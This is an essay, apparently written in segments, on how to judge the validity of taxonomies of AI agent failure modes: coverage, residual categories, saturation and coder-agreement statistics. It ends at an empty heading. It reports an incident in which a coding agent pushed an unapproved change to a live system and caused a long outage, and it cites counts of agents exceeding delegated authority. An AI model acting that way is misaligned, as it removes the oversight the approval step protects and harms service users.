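# How to Tell Whether a Taxonomy of AI Failure Modes Is Valid

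## What is a taxonomy of AI failure modes, and what would make it valid?

A taxonomy of AI failure modes is a set of named, defined categories for the ways AI systems fall short of their purpose. Most of the taxonomies discussed here concern agents, which are systems where a language model plans a task, calls software tools and acts on the results, sometimes alongside other agents. Each run of an agent leaves a trace, the full record of what it wrote and did. Researchers collect traces or incident reports, group the failures that look alike and name each group.

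A failure mode is a recurring way of failing. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) give each mode a name, a description and an evidence pattern, which is the set of signs in a trace that let a reader recognise it. In one of their modes, "premature reasoning truncation", the agent stops a multi-step chain of reasoning before it reaches a final answer. The same group's earlier taxonomy, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), is the usual reference for teams of agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced MAST and derives its 14 modes, in three groups, from 150 traces. MAST's definitions are short. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) glosses "step repetition" as an agent repeating earlier steps without progress, and "incorrect verification" as an agent approving an erroneous output.

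Coders, the people or models who assign the categories, can interpret short definitions differently, so a careful taxonomy comes with a codebook of written definitions, examples and decision rules. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a checklist of yes/no questions. For example, it has separate categories for agents that depart from a correct plan and agents that form a wrong plan, and the coder chooses between them by asking whether the plan is correct.

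### One failed run, several labels

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with an engineer's elevated permissions. Two people were supposed to approve any change to a live system, but the agent went ahead without their approval, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about thirteen hours.

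A coder who labels by symptom would call this an outage, or an unapproved change to a live system. Labelling by cause is harder because the short account doesn't establish the cause. The permissions may have been too broad, or the agent may have misjudged what it was allowed to do to fix the bug. A coder who labels by responsible component could choose the model that selected the action or the access controls that allowed it. A label by harm would record thirteen hours of lost service for people who had never dealt with the agent. Wang and colleagues file the case under "overextension of delegated authority", which describes what went wrong between the agent and the people who had delegated to it. All of these labels are defensible, but they would lead different people to fix different things.

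Even with a full trace, experts can label the same fault inconsistently. TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a set of agent traces with expert annotations. In one trace, the model repeatedly sent malformed arguments to a page-scrolling tool. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the annotators blamed the tool in steps 4 and 5 but the model in steps 6 and 7, though the fault was identical.

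One failure can also cause another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a tool error that triggers a reasoning error as the agent tries to recover, which then leads to an infinite loop. This could be classified as a tool failure or as a loop. The book's table does at least put symptoms, detection and remedy in separate columns. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by where they appear in the trace (in reasoning, control flow or action), but acknowledges that a single failed step can cascade into the symptoms an observer sees, so a failure may not appear where it began.

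### What counts as one case

Before sorting cases, a researcher has to decide what counts as one. Wang and colleagues observe that errors, harms, risks and failures of function "are not interchangeable" as units of classification, and the published taxonomies support this.

TRAIL classifies single errors. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, about 5.7 per trace, and categories such as rate limiting (a server refuses requests because too many have arrived), authentication errors and formatting errors make sense at that level of detail. MAST applies to the whole run, and modes such as "task derailment" describe how a run unfolds. *AgentRx*, which falls between the two, identifies the critical failure step of a run and gives that step exactly one label.

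Wang and colleagues classify 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 modes. One is "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", which grows over months of use, so the trace of a single run could not contain it. Rate-limit errors do appear in traces, but newspapers will rarely report them. The incidents and the traces could each fit their own taxonomy perfectly, and the two taxonomies could still share almost no categories. The counts are not comparable either, because a run with six formatting errors adds six to a tally of errors but at most one to a tally of failed runs.

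Which failure modes occur also depends on the setting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private context instead of sharing a workspace, and reports that three MAST modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) do not arise there. The absence of step repetition is a little surprising, since a lone agent can surely repeat itself. The paper also adds modes that MAST lacks, such as a capability that one agent has and the others never discover.

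### What people do with the categories

The least demanding use of a taxonomy is as a shared vocabulary, which only requires people to mean roughly the same thing by the same word. Cemri and colleagues complain that without one, developers diagnose the same failure from scratch on every run and describe it in prose that nobody else can reuse.

Counting incidents requires further assumptions. Wang and colleagues found "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user delegated, in 261 of their 695 incidents. Treating that count as a fact about the corpus assumes that another coder would have picked out much the same incidents. Treating it as a fact about agents in general also assumes that reported incidents resemble unreported ones. Wang and colleagues decline to generalize in this way. They write that their counts describe what reached the public record, and they draw no inference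 from differences in size.

Anyone who compares models by their failure profiles also assumes that the differences come from the models and not from the sorting procedure. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had nearly finished such a comparison, then showed that its results depended on the sorting procedure. In his corpus of mathematical reasoning failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, and his classifier assigned the first category that matched. When he swapped the order of two tests, the most common failure changed in eleven of twelve models.

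People also use a failure's category to infer what will fix it, and some taxonomies build this inference into their structure. Cemri and colleagues assign a failure to one group if the remedy lies in the software around the agents, to another if it lies in an agent's role, and to a third if the agent needs knowledge of the task. A coding agent that reflected on its failures in free text solved 60% of a set of software problems. It solved 68% when it used the categories from their taxonomy, MAST, and 70% when it used categories induced from its own traces. Naming failures therefore seems to help, but we can't tell from an overall success rate whether any particular name points to the right fix.

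### The properties in plain words

Coverage is the share of cases in a corpus that fit at least one category. A taxonomy with full coverage is exhaustive for that corpus, and adding a residual category such as "other" makes any taxonomy exhaustive.

Mutual exclusivity means that no case belongs to two categories. It can come from how the categories are defined or merely from the coding rules. *AgentRx* achieves it by allowing one label at one step, whereas Wang and colleagues let coders assign every failure mode that an incident's sources support. A one-label rule hides overlap between categories, even if half the cases would have fit two.

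Reliability between coders is the degree to which they independently assign the same cases to the same categories. Researchers usually report it as kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it consistent but inaccurate. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is also useless, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Cemri and colleagues require four AI judges (language models acting as coders) to agree on how to apply a taxonomy before they release it. They state that this step certifies that the categories are applied consistently, not that they are correct.

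Discriminant validity is evidence that two categories describe different failures. If "ignored other agent's input" and "information withholding" always appeared in the same runs and responded to the same changes, there would be little reason to keep both.

Predictive usefulness is how much knowing a failure's category helps to forecast an outcome or choose a remedy. Measuring it requires a comparison with what one would predict or choose without knowing the category. For example, "tool error" may predict that a run will fail, but if every run in the corpus failed, knowing the category doesn't improve the forecast.

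### Three accounts of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people infer from the categories. Researchers have recently brought the idea to AI from psychological and educational testing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. They separate four levels: the loose background concept, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. For a failure mode such as hallucination, these would be the everyday idea, the codebook's definition, the coders with their instructions, and the labels. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers tend to skip from the loose idea straight to the instrument. When two coders then disagree, nobody can tell whether the definition or its application is at fault. They add that evidence of validity gathered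 in one context may not hold in another, and that high-stakes uses call for a higher standard.

Current practice gives some reason to worry. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers also worked from a codebook, and on 46 papers that they reviewed twice, their agreement averaged a middling 0.52 on a variant of kappa. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examines the same concern statistically, by checking whether scores are correlated across benchmarks for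 the same ability and uncorrelated across benchmarks for different abilities.

The theory this work draws on is not settled, though, and different versions of it set different requirements for a valid failure category. MAST's "incorrect verification" can serve as a test case.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with postulated attributes, such as anxiety, that no single observation can settle. It calls them constructs. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of lawlike statements that link it to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. In the paper's example, a test might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate with sweating palms after bad news and with friends' ratings of tenseness. They do not correlate with social class or career aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the rival explanation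 that the test measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl consider a construct too loosely defined to be useful if its predictions keep failing.

By this standard, "incorrect verification" needs its own network of expected relationships. One would expect it to become rarer when the checking agent can run the code, to precede wrong answers that the system presents as finished, and to depend little on how verbose the agents are. Cronbach and Meehl also insist that users of a construct accept substantially the same network. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second will fail to convince the first. "Hallucination" has the same problem. TRAIL includes invented tool results under it, so a team that reserves the word for false statements about the world would count differently.

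Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score and the actions they base on it, not to the test itself. He used "score" for any coding of observed regularities, including qualitative ones, and applied it to situations and objects as well as persons, so a label on an agent's trace fits his definition. The professional standards for American testing partly follow him. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, explains that their definition of validity combines interpretation and use in one concept. The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in which evaluators write out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion, check each assumption in it, and require more evidence for more ambitious conclusions.

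On this view, we can only ask whether a category such as *incorrect verification* is valid for a particular use. It might be valid for flagging runs that a developer should read, but not for ranking two models. The ranking could go wrong through either of Messick's two main threats to validity. The codebook may be too narrow, so that coders catch an explicit "looks correct" but miss an agent that approves by saying nothing. Or the labels may partly reflect something irrelevant, such as how much a model writes about its checks, since a model that writes them out gives coders more to find fault with than one that checks nothing.

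Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, considered all this far too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, explains that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the instrument, while Messick treats it as a property of the inference. Supporters of the causal view often cite phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things released. If validity depends on how well current theory supports an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston were valid until the theory collapsed. On the causal account, they were never valid because phlogiston does not exist.

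The hardest standard for a failure category to meet is that some condition of the system, such as a checker that approves everything it receives, is present in some runs and absent in others, and causes coders to apply the label. If coders instead wrote "incorrect verification" whenever a wrong final answer followed a checking step, they would agree with each other, but their label would only measure wrong answers in systems that have a checking step. Psychiatry has had a similar long dispute over whether diagnoses that clinicians could agree on were valid.

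### Must the categories be real?

An older dispute about natural and practical kinds underlies these accounts. A natural kind is a grouping that exists regardless of people's interests, and the chemical elements are the standard example. A practical kind is a grouping that people define because it is useful to them, as gardeners do with weeds. Must failure modes be natural kinds for a taxonomy of them to be valid?

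Cronbach and Meehl addressed a version of this question for factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying dimensions. They warned that anyone who treats the dimensions as "real dimensions" of personality takes on a substantial burden of proof. One can also treat them as a "working reference frame", in which case the best construct is the one that supports the most inferences most directly. Borsboom and colleagues would be unlikely to accept this second view, because their definition of validity first requires that the attribute exist.

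Cemri and colleagues take the practical view. They say they "induce" a taxonomy and avoid the word "infer" because it would suggest that a true taxonomy is hidden somewhere, "when there is none". They sort their categories into three groups by where the repair would be made, and call this grouping a scaffold. The grouped version did better than a flat list of the same kind of categories by 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was statistically conclusive. They also report that taxonomies induced for six domains overlapped by only 14% on average. This fits the practical view, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method calls for domain-specific categories and we would expect it to find some.

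The answer may differ from one category to the next, even within a single taxonomy. TRAIL's "rate limiting" easily passes Borsboom's test because a server refuses a request and returns the error code 429, which the coder reads in the trace. "Goal deviation", from the same taxonomy, depends on what the coder thinks the goal was and how much departure from it counts as deviation. It may still be useful, but anyone who defends it as a practical category needs to show instead that people who use it do something better than people who don't. If the category is meant to guide repairs, their repairs should work more often.

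## What does it prove that every failure in a corpus fits a category?

It proves very little about the categories. If each case goes into exactly one group, the sorting is what mathematicians call a partition, and every partition of a corpus includes every case by definition. Researchers who introduce a taxonomy often report that every failure they collected fit somewhere in it, which sounds like a test that the taxonomy passed, but any other partition of the same failures would pass it too.

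There are many ways to partition even a small set of failures. Three failed runs have five partitions, because they can form one group of three, three groups of one, or a pair and a single run (in three ways, depending on which run is alone). Ten runs have 115,975 partitions, and twenty have more than 51 trillion. One partition of the ten runs might group them by cause, and another by the day of the week they took place. Every partition has full coverage, so reporting full coverage gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Allowing several labels per case makes the number of possible groupings even larger.

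Sorting failures by weekday would cover every case, and coverage can't distinguish between serious taxonomies either. Swapping the order of two tests changed Beesetty's comparison of models but could not have changed his coverage, because a case that matches at least one category gets a label whichever test comes first.

Unlike a bare partition, a taxonomy defines its categories. Those definitions can fail to fit a new case, so covering new cases could in principle be some evidence for the taxonomy, unless it has an "other" category, which covers any case the rest don't.

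### Full coverage through "other"

Psychiatrists have long experience of how badly a residual category can work. The fourth edition of the DSM, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, specified two eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Everyone else with a clinically severe eating disorder received the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified" (EDNOS). Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, explain that to make this diagnosis, clinicians first decided that the patient had a clinically severe eating disorder, then ruled out anorexia and bulimia. The patient didn't need to show any particular feature.

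Fairburn and Bohn compiled figures from four samples of adult outpatients, and eating disorder NOS was the most common diagnosis in all of them. Its share ranged from 50.3% to 70.5%, with a weighted average of 60.0%. In *Thinking afresh about the classification of eating disorders*, Fairburn and Cooper (2007) add that the same seems to be true of inpatients and adolescents. The manual had a category for every case, but for most of these outpatients the diagnosis only ruled out two other disorders.

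In *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS*, Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues (2007) checked whether such cases were mild, or were near misses that slightly looser definitions would have caught. They studied 170 consecutive patients at two British clinics, of whom 102 had eating disorder NOS, 60 had bulimia and eight had anorexia. The patients with NOS had been ill for 8.2 years on average, and their symptoms were about as severe as those of the patients with bulimia.

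The researchers then loosened the criteria for the two named disorders. For example, they raised the weight limit for anorexia and required one binge a week for bulimia instead of two. With one exception, at least half the sample stayed in the residual category, even when the researchers combined all the changes. The exception also counted any episode of uncontrolled eating as a binge, however little the person ate, and it still left 36.5% in that category. Most of the residual patients had features of both anorexia and bulimia in combinations that the manual had no specific category for, so moving the thresholds did little to reclassify them.

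The residual label made this easy to overlook. Fairburn and Bohn found no studies of how to treat eating disorder NOS, apart from work on one small subgroup, even though it was the diagnosis clinicians made most often. In some countries, patients with this diagnosis also faced restrictions on treatment or reimbursement. They proposed moving most of the cases into a new category called "mixed eating disorder", and admitted that this was "something of a sleight of hand". They hoped a proper name would attract research, and they may well have been right, but the change would have shrunk the residual category before anyone had learned anything new about the patients.

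The next edition, DSM-5, made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis. *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns* compares the two editions in a small sample of people with obesity, who are not typical of patients at eating disorder clinics. Residual diagnoses made up 93% of the eating disorder cases under the old criteria and 66% under the new ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. DSM-5 lists examples for its residual category, but a third of the residual cases matched none of them.

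Anyone who reports coverage for a taxonomy of AI failures should give the share of cases that fit a *named* category and the number left over.

### When to stop building

Even without a residual category, a taxonomy almost automatically covers the whole corpus it was built from. Researchers group the failures, and when one fits nowhere, they widen a definition or add a category. They stop when every failure fits, so full coverage mainly shows when they stopped.

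*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) turned this into an explicit procedure. Its taxonomies consist of dimensions, each with a set of options (called characteristics), and every object has exactly one option in each dimension. The researcher first decides what the taxonomy is for, then works in rounds, either grouping real objects or deriving dimensions from theory. After each round, the researcher checks the taxonomy against a list of ending conditions.

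Eight of the conditions are objective. The researcher must have examined all the objects or a representative sample. The last round must not have added, merged or split any dimensions or characteristics, or merged or split any objects. Every characteristic must apply to at least one object. The last three conditions forbid duplicate dimensions, duplicate characteristics within a dimension, and duplicate combinations of characteristics. The other five conditions are subjective. The taxonomy should be concise, robust (able to tell objects apart well enough to be of interest), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

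Even under these rules, researchers can't stop just because every case examined so far fits. In an example, Nickerson and colleagues classify mobile phone applications, beginning with voice calls, messaging and television. In one round, they define two dimensions: whether the user interacts with the application in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. All three applications fit, but the researchers continue because the round added dimensions and there are other applications to examine.

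Meeting the conditions is still fairly weak evidence of quality. The weekday taxonomy meets all eight objective conditions, as long as at least one run failed on each day of the week. Only the subjective conditions rule it out, and the researcher who built the taxonomy judges whether it meets those. Nickerson and colleagues call their five subjective conditions necessary for a useful taxonomy but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they could offer was that other people use it, which they admit is tautological. None of the thirteen conditions requires a second person to sort the same objects or anyone to check whether the categories predict anything.

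Their method has become standard in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing, but researchers there don't usually evaluate a taxonomy after building it. Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch (2020), in *Criteria as a Prelude for Guiding Taxonomy Evaluation*, found 201 articles that built a taxonomy and only 63 that evaluated one. The 54 articles that named their criteria used 43 different ones. Comprehensiveness, the criterion closest to coverage, appears in 25 articles, reliability in four and construct validity in two. Usefulness is the most common, appearing in 34, but half of those articles don't explain who would find the taxonomy useful or for what. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found a similar share, with 56 evaluations among 164 taxonomy articles. The two surveys share authors and draw on the same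 literature, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Taxonomies of AI failures may do better or worse.

### Saturation, and the chance of something new

The condition that the last round added nothing resembles what qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in the 1960s as a rule for when to stop collecting data. A category is saturated when further cases reveal nothing new about it. A looser version requires only that further cases stop adding new categories.

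Whether a taxonomy reaches saturation depends on which cases the researcher reads next. If a failure mode occurs in one run out of a hundred, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in the next 20 runs, so a researcher who stops after 20 runs without a new category will probably never see it. Reading more traces of the same kind helps with rare failures but not with failures that only occur elsewhere. A thousand traces from one coding benchmark may contain none of the ways a travel-booking agent fails, and the taxonomies that Cemri and colleagues induced in different domains overlapped very little.

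Saturation also depends on the analyst. Someone with a category called "planning error" can file almost any odd decision under it and will reach saturation quickly. Someone who distinguishes wrong plans, missing steps and steps in the wrong order will keep finding new categories in the same traces for much longer. An analyst who already believes the list is complete may also stop noticing failures that don't fit.

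It is possible to estimate how much is still missing. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. If *N* is the number of cases and *n*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

P(next case is of an unseen type) ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

If a team sorts 40 failed runs into 15 tool errors, 11 formatting errors, eight cases of repeated steps, two of lost instructions, and four other types with one run each, its coverage is 100%. But *n*₁/*N* is 4/40, so the next failed run has roughly a one in ten chance of being a type the team hasn't seen. The formula works because each run can be treated in turn as the next one, with the other 39 as the runs already seen. Its type would be new only if no other run shared it, which is true of four of the 40.

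The estimate assumes that the next run comes from the same source as the first 40, so it can fail once the developer changes the model or adds a tool. It also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types. If they merge the four rare types into "miscellaneous", no type occurs exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, even though the runs haven't changed.

### Two corpora of AI incidents

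Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. They assigned each incident up to two harms and as many failure modes as applied. Their codebook began with categories from earlier taxonomies, and they revised it as they worked through the incidents, ending with 41 harms and 14 failure modes.

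They write that they "validated and revised" the earlier taxonomies of harm, meaning that they applied the old categories to real incidents and changed or added categories where the fit was poor. That is a sensible way to improve a codebook, but the final categories cover the same incidents that shaped them.

Some of their coding rules also made it unlikely that an incident would go unlabeled. If a report didn't establish that anyone had come to harm, the coders coded the worst case they could imagine. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered for it. Li and colleagues also omitted categories with no incidents from their figures, so the published taxonomy automatically meets Nickerson's condition about empty categories.

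Their counts allow a rough Good-Turing estimate. Twelve harms occur only once, among them job loss, addiction and labor exploitation. Dividing 12 by 499 gives about 2.4%, or roughly one harm new to the corpus for every 40 further incidents. Such a harm might still be in an earlier taxonomy, so this is not the chance that the codebook fails. The same calculation for failure modes gives zero, since even the rarest of the 14, "failure of commonsense reasoning", occurs twice. This is probably because the failure modes are broader than the harms, so it doesn't show that the incidents have revealed every failure mode. "Malicious use" alone covers 198 incidents, including fraud, disinformation, defamation and sexual deepfakes.

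*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim about how well a taxonomy covers a corpus. The taxonomy classifies responses to AI incidents, such as disabling a feature or paying compensation, rather than the failures, but the same logic applies. The researchers started with an MIT taxonomy of 23 subcategories derived from 13 published frameworks. They collected 9,705 news articles about incidents and had a language model extract the responses and propose groupings. They turned the groupings that didn't match the MIT taxonomy into nine new subcategories. The model then sorted 6,893 records into the resulting 32 subcategories, and only 67 records, about 1%, received no label except "other".

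The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reports that the new subcategories increased the coverage of the original ones by 67%. That figure is the number of labels in new subcategories (9,629) divided by the number in old ones (14,365). Added coverage would be the number of records that fit none of the original subcategories but fit a new one. The ratio doesn't measure this because a record could have up to five labels, so a record with a new label could also have had old ones.

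Popchanovska and colleagues dropped this reading in a revised version. They now write that the label shares "do not measure an expansion of the taxonomy itself", which grew from 23 subcategories to 32. They also acknowledge that some of the additions subdivide what the MIT taxonomy already contained. Two of these, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support, account for 3,222 of the 9,629 new labels, so at least a third went to responses that already had some place in the old taxonomy.

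The 1% in "other" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because coders, human or not, can keep a residual category small by putting awkward cases into the nearest named category. In one record, an engineer interrupted a company event in protest and an executive answered, "I heard your protest, thank you." That record was labeled as denial and defensive responses, and the researchers themselves cite it as a poor fit. Another record that also received labels is mostly general advice to the public about phishing messages.

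"Validation" means two things in this work, and neither tests how well the taxonomy covers incidents in general. For the March version, the researchers hand-picked a validation set of 50 articles from about 200 search results and used it to check what kinds of article their corpus contained. For the revised version, two annotators independently labelled 300 records that the model had already classified, and they agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.76. But these records came from the corpus that had supplied the new subcategories, and both the annotators and the model worked from the subcategories' names without their definitions. The agreement shows that people understand the names in much the same way. Popchanovska and colleagues say it doesn't establish that every label is correct.

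### When coverage does count

A failure that fits no category can be the most informative one in the corpus, and researchers find it by checking coverage. Li and colleagues came across magazines that had closed their submission portals because AI-written stories were overwhelming the editors. None of the earlier taxonomies they had reviewed included a category for this harm, so they added one, "overburdening ecosystems", which eventually covered 26 incidents.

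They found a much larger gap in the failure modes. The taxonomy they started from covered engineering failures, but 301 of the 499 incidents involved a failure in how people used the system. A team that kept the original list could have found some label for many of these incidents and still missed the main thing that went wrong.

Coverage is a real test only if researchers fix the codebook first and then collect cases that weren't used to build it. Coders must also be free to leave a case unclassified, and the test is stricter if they describe each failure in their own words before seeing the categories. Low coverage then counts against the taxonomy, provided the new cases are of the kind it was meant for. If 15 of 50 new failures fit no named category, the taxonomy is missing something, and researchers can look for it in those 15 cases.

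A high coverage score is weaker evidence. If all 50 failures in a random sample fit the taxonomy, the true share of misfits could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Broad categories also make a high score easy to get, since "technical failure" and "human failure" would together cover almost anything. Covering 90% of new cases with fourteen narrow categories is harder than covering 99% with two broad ones, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without the category definitions.

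## What does an agreement figure between coders show?

A taxonomy can cover every failure in a corpus even if no two people would sort those failures the same way. The usual check for consistent sorting is a kappa statistic, which measures only how far particular coders agreed beyond chance on particular traces, although people often draw much broader conclusions from it.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which the coders agree, but they would agree on some cases by chance. Two coders who flip coins to decide whether a trace contains a failure mode will agree on about half the traces. If each says yes at random to 5% of traces, they will agree on about 90%, almost always because both said no.

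The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. If *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e is the agreement expected by chance, the coders beat chance by *P*o − *P*e, and the most they could have beaten it by is 1 − *P*e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

To calculate *P*e, Cohen imagined that both coders label at random but keep their own rates of saying yes. If one says yes to a share *a* of the traces and the other to a share *b*, they will both say yes to a share *ab* and both say no to a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). *P*e is the sum of these last two shares.

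Suppose two coders check 100 traces for "incorrect verification". Both say yes to 40 traces and both say no to 40. On the other 20, each coder says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the traces. Each says yes to half the traces, so *P*e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose the coders check the same traces for a rarer failure mode. Both say yes to five traces and both say no to 85. They disagree on the other ten, with each coder saying yes to five of them. Agreement rises to 90%, but kappa falls. Each coder said yes to only ten traces, so *P*e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

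### Is the drop a flaw?

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that the drop is justified. Coders can easily agree that a rare failure is absent, so their agreement should be judged on where it is present. They show that, for a rare category, kappa is close to the share of one coder's yes labels that the other coder also gave. In the second example that share is five out of ten. Even with 90% agreement, if a developer used one coder's labels to choose which runs to repair, switching coders would replace half the runs on the list.

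The statistician Kilem Gwet thinks the problem is Cohen's idea of chance. Gwet, in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, points out that coders don't guess on every case. They get the textbook cases right and guess, if at all, on the hard ones, so a formula that treats every label as random will overestimate chance agreement. His alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different *P*e. For a yes/no label, with π as the average share of yes labels, it is

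*P*e = 2π(1 − π)

This is 0.50 when yes and no are equally common and shrinks as either becomes rare. AC1 is therefore 0.60 in the first example, the same as kappa, but 0.88 in the second.

Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that this formula's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two coders *disagree* if they label independently at the same rate. AC1 can therefore be high even when the coders' labels are unrelated. The last two rows below apply their argument to a failure mode that each coder finds in 10 of 100 traces.

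| | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mode | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rare mode | 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Rare mode, labels unrelated | 1 | 81 | 18 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Rare mode, no yes in common | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the coders never agreed on where the failure was, yet AC1 is still 0.76. Most categories in a failure taxonomy are rare, and AC1 would make nearly all of them look reliable, even though Gwet may well be right that coders don't guess the way Cohen imagined. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, which would include almost every category in a taxonomy of a dozen.

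Kappa's sensitivity to rare categories is also a drawback. Suppose two coders each catch 90% of the real cases of a failure and wrongly flag 5% of the other traces. If half the traces contain the failure, their kappa will be about 0.72. If only one in twenty does, it will be about 0.41, even with the same coders and codebook. Comparing kappas from two taxonomies is therefore misleading if their corpora contain different mixes of failures. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by publishing the four counts alongside their preferred coefficient.

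### More coders, missing labels and several labels per case

Cohen's kappa only works for two coders who both label every case. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, allows any fixed number of coders by counting the pairs who agree. If two coders label a trace "step repetition" and a third labels it "task derailment", one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the trace scores one third. Fleiss also pooled everyone's labels to calculate chance agreement, while Cohen used each coder's own label rates. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling when the aim is to learn whether other coders could reproduce the labels, though they find the choice rarely changes the result much.

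Krippendorff's alpha comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly identical when the categories are unordered and there are many cases. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends alpha as the standard because it also works with missing labels, small samples and numerical ratings.

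Missing labels are common when there are many coders. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) had 1,038 doctors diagnose cases from a set of nine written ones, but each doctor saw at most two, which rules out Cohen's kappa. Two doctors agreed about 55% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance, which gives an alpha of 0.48.

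Alpha can also be weighted so that some disagreements count less than others. A team could count a mix-up between two kinds of planning error as half a disagreement, and a mix-up between a planning error and a server fault as a full one. But the team has to choose those weights, and different weights give different alphas for the same labels.

In their usual form, all of these measures require each case to have exactly one category. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues let coders give an incident several failure modes, so they would need a different measure. One option is to treat each category as a separate yes/no question, calculate a kappa for each, and average or pool the results. Another is to measure overlap. If one coder chooses "tool error" and "step repetition" and the other chooses "tool error" and "wrong plan", they share one of the three categories used, so the overlap is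 one third.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) extends Fleiss' kappa to this situation. In this version, two coders agree on a category if both apply it or both leave it out. With 14 failure modes and one or two labels per trace, most of the raw agreement will come from labels that nobody applied, so the correction for chance has to discount much of it. A category that every coder applies to every case adds nothing to the total, even though the coders agreed on it perfectly.

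Moons and Vandervieren's worked example shows how much an agreement figure depends on the method used to calculate it. Three teachers marked six answers to a mathematics question by ticking whichever of five feedback items applied. Moons and Vandervieren's measure gave 0.69, the overlap method 0.60, and a method based on correlations 0.38. Part of the gap arises because their measure gives some items more weight and allows for items that teachers could tick only after ticking others. Still, when a taxonomy allows several labels per case, readers need to know which method produced the agreement figure.

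### How high is high enough?

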